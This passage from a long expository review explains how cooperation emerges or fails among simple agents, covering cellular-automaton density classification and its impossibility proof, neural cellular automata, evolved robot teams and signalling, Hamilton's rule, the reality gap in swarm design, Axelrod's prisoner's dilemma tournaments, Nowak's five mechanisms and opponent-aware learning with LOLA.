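The analysis also explains the errors. In one run that started with 48% 1s, the cells had formed blocks after eight steps, with a total of 65 1s and 44 0s. The boundaries then compared these blocks correctly, but the result was wrong. In other cases the blocks have the right totals, but small blocks of the majority state lie isolated among larger blocks of the other state and disappear before they can affect the result. These errors become more frequent on larger rings.

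### Why no two-state rule is always right

In 1995, Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no rule of this kind classifies every starting configuration correctly on rings of every size, however many neighbours determine a cell's next state. In *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, Bušić, Fatès and colleagues give a short proof that also covers rules with random choices. They show that a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s.

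Suppose that a perfect rule with a seven-cell neighbourhood turns some ring of nine cells with five 1s into a ring with six. We can then build a ring of 1,001 cells from 100 copies of the original pattern followed by 101 0s. This ring has 500 1s and 501 0s, so the rule must turn every cell to 0. Within the row of copies, all but the three cells at each end have the same neighbourhoods as on the small ring, so they change in the same way. Each copy therefore gains a 1, except for possible differences at those six end cells, and after one step the ring has at least 594 1s. The rule depends only on the current state, so it must now turn every cell to 1, as it would for any ring with a majority of 1s. That is the wrong answer for the original start.

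Similar constructions exclude every other change in the number of 1s, so a perfect rule would have to keep that number constant. But the task requires the rule to turn five 1s into nine, so no perfect rule exists.

The proof does not establish how accurate a rule can be on a ring of a given size, so the search for better rules continued. The proof also depends on the exact task: identical cells on a ring, two states, one unchanging rule and an answer written in every cell. Relaxing one of these conditions can make the problem solvable.

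### Ways round the proof

In *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, Fukś solves the task perfectly by running two rules in sequence, each with a neighbourhood of only three cells. Under the traffic rule, each 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell holds a 0, like a car on a circular road. This preserves the number of 1s but spreads them out. If 1s are in the majority, every pair of adjacent 0s eventually disappears, while at least one pair of adjacent 1s remains. The cells then switch to the local majority rule, and the remaining pairs of 1s grow until they fill the ring.

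A ring of nine cells needs three steps of the traffic rule and four of the majority rule. The last cell in each row is next to the first:

| Step | Ring |
|---|---|
| **Start** | 111110000 |
| **Traffic 1** | 111101000 |
| **Traffic 2** | 111010100 |
| **Traffic 3** | 110101010 |
| **Majority 1** | 111010101 |
| **Majority 2** | 111101011 |
| **Majority 3** | 111110111 |
| **Majority 4** | 111111111 |

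The majority rule alone would never have changed the starting row. Fukś proved that the sequence works for every ring, but all cells must switch rules at the right moment, which depends on the size of the ring. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that this requires a central controller to count the steps. The solution therefore gives up some of what makes bottom-up design attractive.

A second bit of memory in each cell would make the controller unnecessary. The cells could use one bit to run the traffic rule indefinitely and the other to record the last kind of pair they belonged to, 11 or 00. Once only 11 pairs remain, they move left around the ring one cell per step, so every cell soon records 11 and never changes it. The proof does not rule this out, because it applies only to cells with two states.

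Randomness also helps. *Non-deterministic density classification with diffusive probabilistic cellular automata* presents a rule under which the probability of ending in all 1s equals the share of 1s at the start. With 75 1s among 149 cells, this rule is right only about 50.3% of the time. Nazim Fatès later found a much better random rule, analysed in *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014). At each step, every cell applies the majority rule with a small probability and the traffic rule otherwise. When 1s are the majority, the traffic rule removes the pairs of 0s. After that, majority updates can only add 1s, so errors arise only from majority updates made before then. Making majority updates rarer can bring the accuracy on a given ring arbitrarily close to 100%, but the ring then takes longer to reach an answer. No single setting is perfect for all rings, because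 the proof by Bušić and colleagues also covers random rules.

How the cells are connected also matters. On an ordinary two-dimensional grid where each cell takes the majority of itself and its four neighbours, a square of four 1s among 0s never disappears. Bušić and colleagues prove that an infinite grid classifies random starting states correctly if each cell takes the majority of itself, the cell above and the cell to the right. *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* (2026) shows that on some networks even the simple local majority rule succeeds.

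### Cellular automata that learn their rule

A neural cellular automaton replaces the table with a small neural network that is the same in every cell, and replaces each cell's single bit with several numbers. During training, a program runs the automaton, measures how far the cells are from the desired result, and traces the error back through all the steps to adjust the network. Unlike the genetic algorithm, which gave no credit for a partly correct ring, this method can use small improvements to guide the search.

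In *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, Singh (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton to do density classification on a ring of 50 cells. Each cell holds eight numbers: one is its vote, and the other seven can carry signals. The network has about 2,200 adjustable values and takes input from only one neighbour on each side. Training took about 600 rounds of 32 starting patterns, or about 19,000 trial runs, whereas one run of the genetic algorithm needed a million. But Singh left out starting patterns within four percentage points of a tie, and about two-thirds of those in the 149-cell test are that close. The results therefore do not show that the trained rule is better than the evolved ones.

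Singh mainly studied what happens when cells misread one another. A block of cells (30% of the ring in the main test) exchanged distorted signals with the rest, so that the vote arrived reversed and the other numbers arrived partly or fully scrambled. The cells took longer to agree as the scrambling increased, and in rings of 20 to 120 cells, the delay grew with ring size. A network trained with many degrees of scrambling was more accurate, and scrambling hardly affected it. Good coordination therefore depended on how varied the training conditions were, as it had for the evolved rules.

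Other researchers have trained cellular automata for harder tasks. *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reports automata that multiply matrices and emulate a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. In an earlier method, the cells of an image jointly decide which handwritten digit it shows. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) extends this method to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. In the extended version, however, the program averages the votes of all the cells to get the final answer, a central count that density classification rules out.

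Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained automata to add binary numbers exactly. They tested every pair of inputs and found at most one error among the 256 pairs of four-bit numbers and seven among the 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Automata trained on numbers of up to three bits could also add eight-bit numbers. Moving signals emerged here too. The carry travels through the cells as a wave and takes about 3.5 steps per bit. But the outputs are correct only within the number of steps used in training, so the user has to know when to read the answer, just as Fukś's cells have to switch rules at the right time.

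## Robots and simulated teams evolved to cooperate

The genetic algorithm that searched for density-classification rules could assign credit easily because all the cells in a ring followed the same rule table. Robots in a team can follow different rules, and some can do well at the expense of others. Anyone who evolves such a team has to decide whose success to reward, and whether cooperation appears can depend on that decision.

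### How a controller evolves

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved controllers for simulated robots two centimetres wide. Ten of them searched a small arena for tokens and pushed them to a zone along a white wall. Each controller was a neural network with eight inputs (seven sensor readings and a constant), three intermediate units and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The strengths of its 32 connections, at eight bits each, made up the robot's genome. Evolution worked as follows:

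1. The program creates 100 teams of ten robots with random genomes.
2. Each team goes through ten simulated trials of three minutes, with the robots and tokens in new random positions each time. The robots earn points for tokens that reach the zone.
3. The program draws parents for the next generation at random, with a probability proportional to their score.
4. As in the search for density-classification rules, it sometimes combines two genomes and flips bits at random, here about 13 of the 256. The new robots replace the old ones, and the program returns to step 2, for 300 generations in all.

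None of these steps contains instructions for finding a token or helping another robot. The designer influences the result mainly through the scores and the choice of parents. The designer decides whether a team consists of ten copies of one genome or ten different genomes, and whether the program selects parents by their own points or by the team's total.

Waibel and colleagues tried all four combinations on three tasks. A single robot could push a small token and earned a point for doing so. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned every team member a point, including those that had not helped.

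| Tokens in the arena | Teams with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| **Six small** | Different robots, selected individually |
| **Four large** | Copies, selected either way |
| **Six small and four large** | Copies, selected either way |

Teams of different robots did best with small tokens because the program could test ten genomes per team instead of one. When the researchers gave all methods the same number of genomes and trials, teams of copies did equally well. With large tokens, the best teams of copies scored up to 70% higher than the best teams of different robots. Part of the reason may be that a robot among copies only has to fit its movements to partners that behave as it does, whereas a robot in a mixed team had nine different partners that changed every generation.

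When the robots in a team were copies of each other, selecting individuals worked as well as selecting teams, because any robot the program picked passed on the genome the whole team shared. Teams of different robots, selected as whole teams, did worst on the first task. Team selection let poor robots reproduce if their team was good, and usually kept good robots in poor teams from reproducing. Working out how much each member contributed to a joint result is called the credit assignment problem.

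Sometimes nobody can measure each robot's contribution separately. In *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues describe small robots called s-bots that can grip one another to form a larger robot, a swarm-bot. The experimenters evolved four identical s-bots, joined in a chain, to move together. Each could sense the force the others exerted on it. Nobody could tell how far an s-bot had travelled by its own effort, so the experimenters scored the progress of the whole chain. The evolved controllers still worked when the experimenters added more s-bots or joined them in other shapes, and a swarm-bot could cross holes and slopes that a single s-bot could not.

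### Evolved football teams

Designers who score the team as a whole must still decide what to score it for. In 1997 RoboCup held a simulated football league in which each side had eleven separate programs, one for each player. The players received noisy information and could hardly communicate. Nearly all entrants wrote their strategies by hand. Luke's *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97* describes how a group at the University of Maryland evolved a team instead.

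Each player's program had one part for running and another for kicking. Evolution assembled both from ready-made elements, such as the direction of the ball, the direction away from team-mates, and a test of whether an opponent was closer to the ball. The group had failed to evolve some skills, including intercepting the ball, so it wrote them by hand. Time was the main constraint, because 100,000 five-minute matches played one after another would take almost a year. The group therefore cut matches to a minute or less, ran up to 32 at once on a supercomputer and kept only 128 teams in the final run. Each team's score came from a single match against another team in the population.

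At first the score combined goals with time in possession, the position of the ball, successful passes and other factors, but whole populations settled on very poor play. Typically every player ran after the ball and tried to kick it into the goal, which Luke calls "kiddie-soccer". The group then scored teams by goal difference alone. Kiddie-soccer still appeared, but the population got past it. Some players began to stay near their own goal when the ball was far away. Later, teams spread out over the field and passed to one another.

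Sending every player after the ball is bad football, but it worked against the early teams. They had no defence, so whoever reached the ball could score from a long way off, and a player who waited in front of the goal or stood free for a pass contributed little. Once most teams played this way, a team could win by keeping a few players back to stop the long shots. The detailed score may have kept teams from evolving this defence, because crowding around the ball also earned points for possession.

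This explanation fits what Luke saw, but there is little evidence for it. The final run took several months and the group could not repeat it, so Luke calls the observations "admittedly anecdotal". The evolved team did beat two hand-written teams in the competition before it lost.

All eleven players in that team ran copies of the same program, but they could still take different positions because each responded to its own place on the field and to what it could see. The group also evolved teams of six squads, each with its own program. Some of these teams seemed to be developing distinct attackers and defenders, but they had six times as much program to evolve and did not become good enough in time.

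### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The Maryland players shared one score, so none could gain while its team-mates lost. Floreano and colleagues simulated a team whose members could. Twenty artificial ants look for four small and four large food items. An ant that brings home a small item gets 1 point. A large item needs two ants and is worth 16 points, which the whole team shares, so each ant gets 0.8. This creates a social dilemma, because the team gains much more from large items, but each ant does better by fetching small ones and taking its share of the large ones that others bring home.

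When the ants had different genomes and the program selected them individually, fewer than 10% became altruists, meaning that they ignored small items and worked only on large ones. In the other three combinations, altruists gradually became dominant. Teams of genetically identical ants scored highest. But when ants with different genomes were selected as teams, they scored no better than the selfish ants, even though most had become altruists. Team selection had removed the conflict of interests, but these ants still had trouble coordinating. The researchers suggest that the program broke up well-matched partners when it mixed the offspring of successful teams in every generation.

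In their token experiments, Waibel and colleagues directly tested how much the scoring matters. They evolved teams of ten different robots and selected each robot individually, in an arena with both kinds of token. For 300 generations, the two robots that delivered a large token received five points each, and the robots collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then gave one point to every team member instead. A large token was still worth ten points in total, but helping no longer gave a robot any advantage over its team-mates. Cooperation soon collapsed, and the robots turned to small tokens. The average score also fell, because selection favours robots that outscore their competitors, even if all of them score lower than before.

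In nature, relatives take the place of copies. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness, a measure of how much more genetically similar they are than two random members of the population. Biologists count b and c in offspring. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. On average, half of that benefit goes to another carrier of the gene.

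Biologists can seldom measure b and c in the wild, but Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set them exactly in a simulation for *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Eight robots pushed eight food items to a wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item, which was worth c, or shared it. If it shared the reward, it got nothing and the other seven divided b equally.

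The researchers set relatedness by mixing copies with other robots. In a group of seven copies and one unrelated robot, for example, two robots drawn at random are copies of each other with a probability of 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots over 500 generations.

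According to the rule, sharing should spread wherever r is greater than c/b, and it did in every case. When c/b was 0.01, unrelated robots shared almost nothing, while robots with a relatedness of 0.25 or more shared nearly everything. When r equalled c/b, neither sharing nor withholding had an advantage. The robots then shared about half the items on average, as they had at the start, and the populations diverged by chance.

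The rule held even though the robots violated some of its assumptions. For instance, it is usually derived for mutations with small effects, but at least 40% of the mutations that the researchers tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The test was easy in that costs and benefits added up, whereas in nature the value of help often depends on how many others are helping. Sharing was also simple, requiring only one output of the network. The results can therefore be used to predict when robots will give something up for others, but are of little use for predicting how well they will work together on a task that requires skill.

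Engineers, unlike biologists, can choose the relatedness, r, within a group. If all the robots are copies, r is 1, and helping evolves whenever the others gain more than the helper loses. Both groups of experiments therefore support using copies for cooperative tasks, but neither included tasks that need specialists, where copies may do worse.

### Signals that robots evolved to withhold

Communication depends on relatedness in the same way. Floreano and colleagues put ten simulated s-bots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. It gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see from a distance. Signalling the food put a robot at a disadvantage by attracting competitors, because only eight robots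 fitted around it.

The researchers compared these teams with others whose blue lights they had disabled. The lights raised scores by 7% to 17% when the robots were copies or when the program selected whole teams. They lowered scores by about 5% when the robots were different and the program selected individuals.

Two signalling systems evolved among copies selected as teams. In 12 of 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison and avoided blue light. Signalling food led to higher scores, but no population switched to it once it had established the other system. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have misled its team-mates or misread their signals. Like the ants on the long branch, the populations that signalled poison stayed with the worse of two solutions because they had started with it.

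Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the selfish case in detail. They used different robots and bred from the 20% with the highest individual scores. At first the robots emitted light at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, more of the light came from around the food, and robots evolved to approach the light. This brought competitors to the food, so robots that emitted less light there left more offspring. The light indicated the food's direction best in generation 16, and much less well within another 30 generations.

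The light never became useless as a sign of food. In the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots emitted no light near the food, but 11.2% still emitted it there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that selection against emitting light near the food weakens as fewer robots do it. When the light carries little information about the food, other robots hardly respond to it, so a robot that emits it loses little.

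The designers had not rewarded concealment, and the robots had no concept of it. Giving these robots a better lamp might not make them report more of what they found, because the obstacle was the way they were scored.

### The reality gap

These robots evolved in simulation because evolution needs too many trials to run on real ones. A single run of the token experiment had 300,000 three-minute trials, which would take one team of real robots 625 days without a break. But a simulator never matches the world exactly. Real wheels slip, sensors differ from one robot to the next, and collisions are hard to predict. This mismatch, called the reality gap, usually lowers performance when designers transfer a controller to physical robots.

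Some controllers evolved in simulation also work well on real robots. The researchers who tested Hamilton's rule had earlier put evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved much as they had in simulation. More systematic comparisons are less encouraging. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested the most popular and advanced methods for evolving neural networks for robot swarms. The networks did well in simulation but not on real robots. The ranking of the methods in simulation also disappeared on real robots, so simulation results could not be used to identify the better method.

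The usual explanation compares the gap to overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern. EvoStick, the standard method for comparison, evolves a network that connects 25 inputs directly to two wheel speeds, according to *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. Evolution can set each of the 50 connections freely. If two simulated robots always slide past each other in a certain way, it can produce a strategy that relies on that detail and fails when real robots get stuck.

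Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMoDe*, therefore gave the search less freedom. Their method combines ready-made modules, which are simple behaviours and conditions for switching between them. In the first version, the behaviours were exploring, stopping, moving towards or away from light, and moving towards or away from other robots. The search can combine up to four behaviours, and it adjusts their settings and the probabilities of switching. To gather robots on a black patch, for example, a controller could make each robot explore until it reaches black floor, then stop, and start exploring again with a small probability if it has few neighbours. People can read such a controller more easily than 50 connection strengths.

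The modules gave good results on two tasks, gathering and foraging, and appeared to transfer well from the simulator to real robots. In a doctoral thesis, Francesca attributes the failures of evolved networks to their ability to represent too many different behaviours. A restricted controller may do worse in the simulator, but it has fewer ways to exploit the simulator's errors.

When the Brussels laboratory that developed AutoMoDe asked human experts to design swarms for five new tasks, the experts' controllers also lost performance on real robots. The experts did better when they had to use AutoMoDe's modules. They still beat the first version of AutoMoDe, but in 2015 a version called Chocolate, with the same modules and a better search method, beat the experts.

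*Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) compares the design methods Chocolate and EvoStick on two robots, the small e-puck and the Mercator. Chocolate's controllers performed satisfactorily on both. When the researchers moved controllers designed for e-pucks to Mercators, EvoStick's lost significantly more performance than Chocolate's. But EvoStick's controllers handled the reality gap better when they were designed for Mercators from the start, which the researchers had not expected. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the robot and the design method, so a result from one platform may not hold on another.

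### Rules derived from the target

AutoMoDe still finds its controllers by trying them out. For some tasks, designers can instead derive the local rules from the result they want. Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal did this in 2014 with TERMES, a system of termite-inspired climbing robots that build with blocks.

The user specifies a structure, and a program turns it into a map of one-way routes that lead onto the structure, across it and off again. Each robot carries this map and follows the routes with a block, which it puts down only where the map calls for one and the heights of the neighbouring stacks allow it. The height check prevents steps too high for a robot to climb and gaps too narrow for a block to fit into. The robots need no messages because they coordinate through stigmergy, as termites do when they build pillars. The blocks already in place determine what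 each robot can do next.

The designers proved that these rules produce the specified structure, however many robots take part and in whatever order they arrive. TERMES thus solves the local-to-global problem for a class of structures. The proof assumes that the robots move and place blocks correctly, and the physical demonstration used only three robots. The method also needs a target that can be specified block by block, and nobody can specify good football that way. Since every robot has a map of the finished structure, the result is less emergent than a termite mound, for which no termite has a plan.

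In the same year, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Nagpal applied hand-designed rules to a much larger group. Their 1,024 Kilobots are about three centimetres wide, move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages only with robots nearby. Each receives the same program and a picture of the desired shape. Four robots, placed by hand, mark the starting point. The others leave the edge of the crowd and move around the outside of the group, working out their position from their distance to robots that have already stopped. They stop once they are inside the shape.

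The Kilobots formed a star and a letter K, each in about 12 hours. Assembly is slow because only robots at the edge can move. With a thousand robots, faults that are rare in a single robot occur in almost every run, so the program makes robots watch for stalled motors and traffic jams. The experiment showed that one local rule can control a thousand imperfect machines, but the researchers supplied that rule, which works for only one kind of task.

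### Newer methods of automatic design

*Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* later applied the modular approach to e-pucks that can also lay and detect an artificial pheromone. The evolved network used for comparison has 61 inputs and seven outputs, so evolution has to set 427 connections instead of 50. If Francesca's explanation is right, adding abilities to a robot makes overfitting more likely unless designers restrict what the search can do with them.

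Another way to deal with the gap is to let robots adapt while they work. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* calls this online design, in contrast to offline design, which finishes before the robots start. Online design uses the real environment, but the robots have to try out bad controllers during the mission. They can also copy successful behaviour from one another, which again raises the question of whose success counts. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review from January 2025, argues that the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's, the better such a swarm performs the user's task.

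Language models can now also write the controllers. In LLM2Swarm, which Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and Mario Fritz presented in 2024, the model either writes and checks controllers before the robots start or runs on each robot and makes decisions during the mission. GenSwarm, a 2025 system, turns an instruction in ordinary language into code and runs it on simulated or real robots. Designers then don't need a long search through random genomes or a score to guide it, and they can read the resulting code, as they can with AutoMoDe's controllers.

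A language model can draw on known designs, but this does not solve the local-to-global problem. A rule that looks sensible in the code can still fail when fifty robots follow it at once. The model may also test its code in a simulator and correct it until it passes, which is another way of fitting a controller to the simulator. Comparisons with AutoMoDe and evolved networks would therefore need the same tasks and physical robots.

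## Self-interested players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Designers can make robots cooperate by giving them all the same genome or by scoring the team as a whole. Neither is possible when the players belong to different owners and each cares only about its own score. In a single prisoner's dilemma, such players defect. But if they meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other has done, and cooperating can raise a player's own score.

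A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that determines each move from the moves so far. Cooperation is hard to justify if both players know which round is the last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that both players defect in the last round because nothing follows it. A move in the round before cannot change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails if there is always some chance of another round.

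### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Fourteen entries came from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, and Axelrod added a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs would score 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected.

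Tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and had the highest average score, 504 points per game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which tit for tat also won. According to his 1980 report, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 62 entrants came from six countries, were mostly computer hobbyists, and could take the lessons of the first tournament into account. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Axelrod drew five game lengths at random, based on a 0.346% chance that any given round would be the last, and used the same five for every pair.

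Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a game, because it defects only after the other player has done so. It won because the tournaments counted total points, and it got most opponents to cooperate. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and its behaviour is easy to recognise.

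One game from the first tournament shows the value of forgiveness. Downing's entry opened with two defections. Tit for tat retaliated and then resumed cooperating, and both programs finished with 597 points. Another entry, which defected for ever once its opponent had defected, scored only 207 against Downing's.

Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which each strategy's share of the entries depended on its success in the previous one. The lowest scorers soon disappeared. A program by Paul Harrington, which had come eighth in the second tournament partly by exploiting weak opponents, spread at first but died out once those opponents were gone. In a 1981 article with William Hamilton, the biologist who proposed the rule on helping relatives, Axelrod reported that tit for tat eventually displaced all the other strategies.

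### How likely another round must be

Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one. A payoff in the next round then counts w times as much as one now, a payoff in the round after that w² times as much, and so on. A player who gets 3 points in every round can therefore expect a total of 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which equals 3/(1 − w).

Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects permanently. Defecting against this player brings 5 points now and 1 in every later round. Continued cooperation is at least as good if

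3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2.

Against tit for tat, permanent defection brings the same payoffs, but a player can also defect once, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then start again. This produces the payoffs 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). Cooperation is at least as good if

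3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²)

which simplifies to 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. There is no need to check more complicated plans. Tit for tat remembers only one move, so whatever is the best reply after one cooperative move is the best reply after all of them. That leaves only constant cooperation, constant defection and alternation.

At w = 0.6, for example, constant cooperation against tit for tat earns 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8. The threat of permanent retaliation would keep a selfish player cooperating, but tit for tat would not. Because tit for tat forgives, it punishes exploitation less, so it works only if the players expect to meet for longer. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 correspond to games that last two and three rounds on average. Axelrod drew the game lengths for his second tournament from a distribution with an average of 289 rounds, so the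 conditions for cooperation were very favourable.

### Why repetition does not guarantee cooperation

Cooperation is an equilibrium above these thresholds, but permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of w. Against a player who always defects, cooperating earns 0 points instead of 1 and has no effect on later rounds. Two players who start out defecting therefore have no reason to stop.

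Axelrod and Hamilton showed how a small cluster of tit-for-tat players can escape from this state. Suppose that members of the cluster play a share p of their games with each other and the rest with permanent defectors, who hardly ever meet the cluster. The members do better than the defectors if

p × 3/(1 − w) + (1 − p) × w/(1 − w) > 1/(1 − w)

which means that p must exceed (1 − w)/(3 − w). At w = 0.9, it is enough for the members to play 5% of their games with each other. A cluster of defectors cannot take over an established tit-for-tat population in the same way, provided w is high enough for tit for tat to be stable. This is encouraging for large populations, but it does not help two agents who have only each other to play with.

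Mistakes are a further problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, which leads the first to retaliate in turn. Nowak and other researchers therefore looked for strategies that recover better. One of them, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. The table shows what happens after player A defects by mistake in round 1 (C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's move first):

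| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | D, C | D, C |
| **2** | C, D | D, D |
| **3** | D, C | C, C |
| **4** | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players now average 2.5 points per round instead of 3, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a long enough game, however rare the mistakes are, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average only 2.25 points, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin.

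Win-stay, lose-shift recovers within two rounds, but its punishment is mild. A player who defects against it once gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. It also cooperates every second round with a player who always defects. Another remedy, generous tit for tat, sometimes cooperates after a defection, which ends the chain of retaliation.

The best strategy also depends on who else is playing. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but can break out of alternating retaliation, and it switches to defection if its opponent seems to be moving at random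 or defects too often.

The field suited tit for tat because many entrants knew about its first victory and had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. On average, players cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed, the cooperation rate fell to 65% and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. They also ran a tournament without reversed moves for 272 strategies, more than 200 of them newer. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries but came 16th overall, and strategies developed by automatic search took most of the top places. These strategies cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

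Even the format of a tournament can change which program wins. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit for tat), Seale and Colman reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, whose winners met in a final, and calculated the result for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. The two most successful programs cooperated with tit for tat until the last two rounds and then defected, which was possible because the game had a fixed length. Tit for tat had won the original tournament largely because it did well against two less cooperative programs, which were absent from most of the finals.

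### Nowak's five mechanisms

Meeting again is only one way in which natural selection can favour cooperation. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak set out five mechanisms and derived a simple condition for each. In these models, a cooperator pays a cost c to give another individual a benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing:

| Mechanism | Why cooperation can spread | Condition |
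|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | Relatives receive the help, and r is their relatedness | r > c/b |
| **Direct reciprocity** | The same two individuals meet again with probability w | w > c/b |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | Individuals help those with a good reputation, which they know with probability q | q > c/b |
| **Network reciprocity** | Cooperators form clusters in a network where each individual has k neighbours on average | b/c > k |
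| **Group selection** | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster, with m groups of at most n members | b/c > 1 + n/m |

If the benefit is three times the cost, for example, then r, w or q must be greater than 1/3. In a network, individuals must have fewer than three neighbours on average, and for group selection the maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups.

Hamilton's rule is the condition for kin selection, and the simulated robots followed it closely. In Nowak's model, the condition for direct reciprocity does not depend on how long a player retaliates, because defecting always saves the same cost c. With Axelrod's payoffs, the thresholds do depend on it, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so one round of punishment deters less than permanent retaliation.

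When the conditions for kin selection, network reciprocity or group selection hold, cooperators do better than defectors however common either type is. The conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity ensure only that established cooperators can resist a few defectors. So even if an engineer raises w by pairing the same agents repeatedly, or raises q by publishing their records, agents that all start out defecting may continue to defect.

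### Agents that learn separately

The entrants in Axelrod's tournaments wrote their strategies by hand, whereas a reinforcement learning agent starts with a more or less random strategy and adjusts it to get more reward. When two such agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma separately, they usually end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point to the well-known shortcoming that each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings.

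At the start of training, an agent's moves hardly depend on what its partner does. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with a partner that effectively tosses a coin yields an average of 1.5 points, while defecting yields 3. Both agents therefore learn to defect more often. This makes cooperation even less rewarding, because the partner cooperates less often. Neither agent considers that its own behaviour could teach the other to cooperate.

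Foerster and colleagues added this possibility in a method called LOLA, after the title of their paper. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step that the agent expects from its partner. The gradient ∇₂V₂ gives the direction in which the partner would change θ₂ to increase its reward, and η is the assumed step size. This direction depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a strategy that leads its partner to learn behaviour useful to the agent. For instance, if the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation.

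In the first experiments, each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each player got −1 point per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, almost the same as constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and in most cases they had learned tit for tat.

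A selfish agent also had a reason to adopt LOLA, since doing so improved its score against either kind of partner. In a further comparison, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against an ordinary learner, while an ordinary learner scored −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent scored −1.04 and an ordinary learner −1.54. An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA and tried to exploit this did slightly worse than a second LOLA agent.

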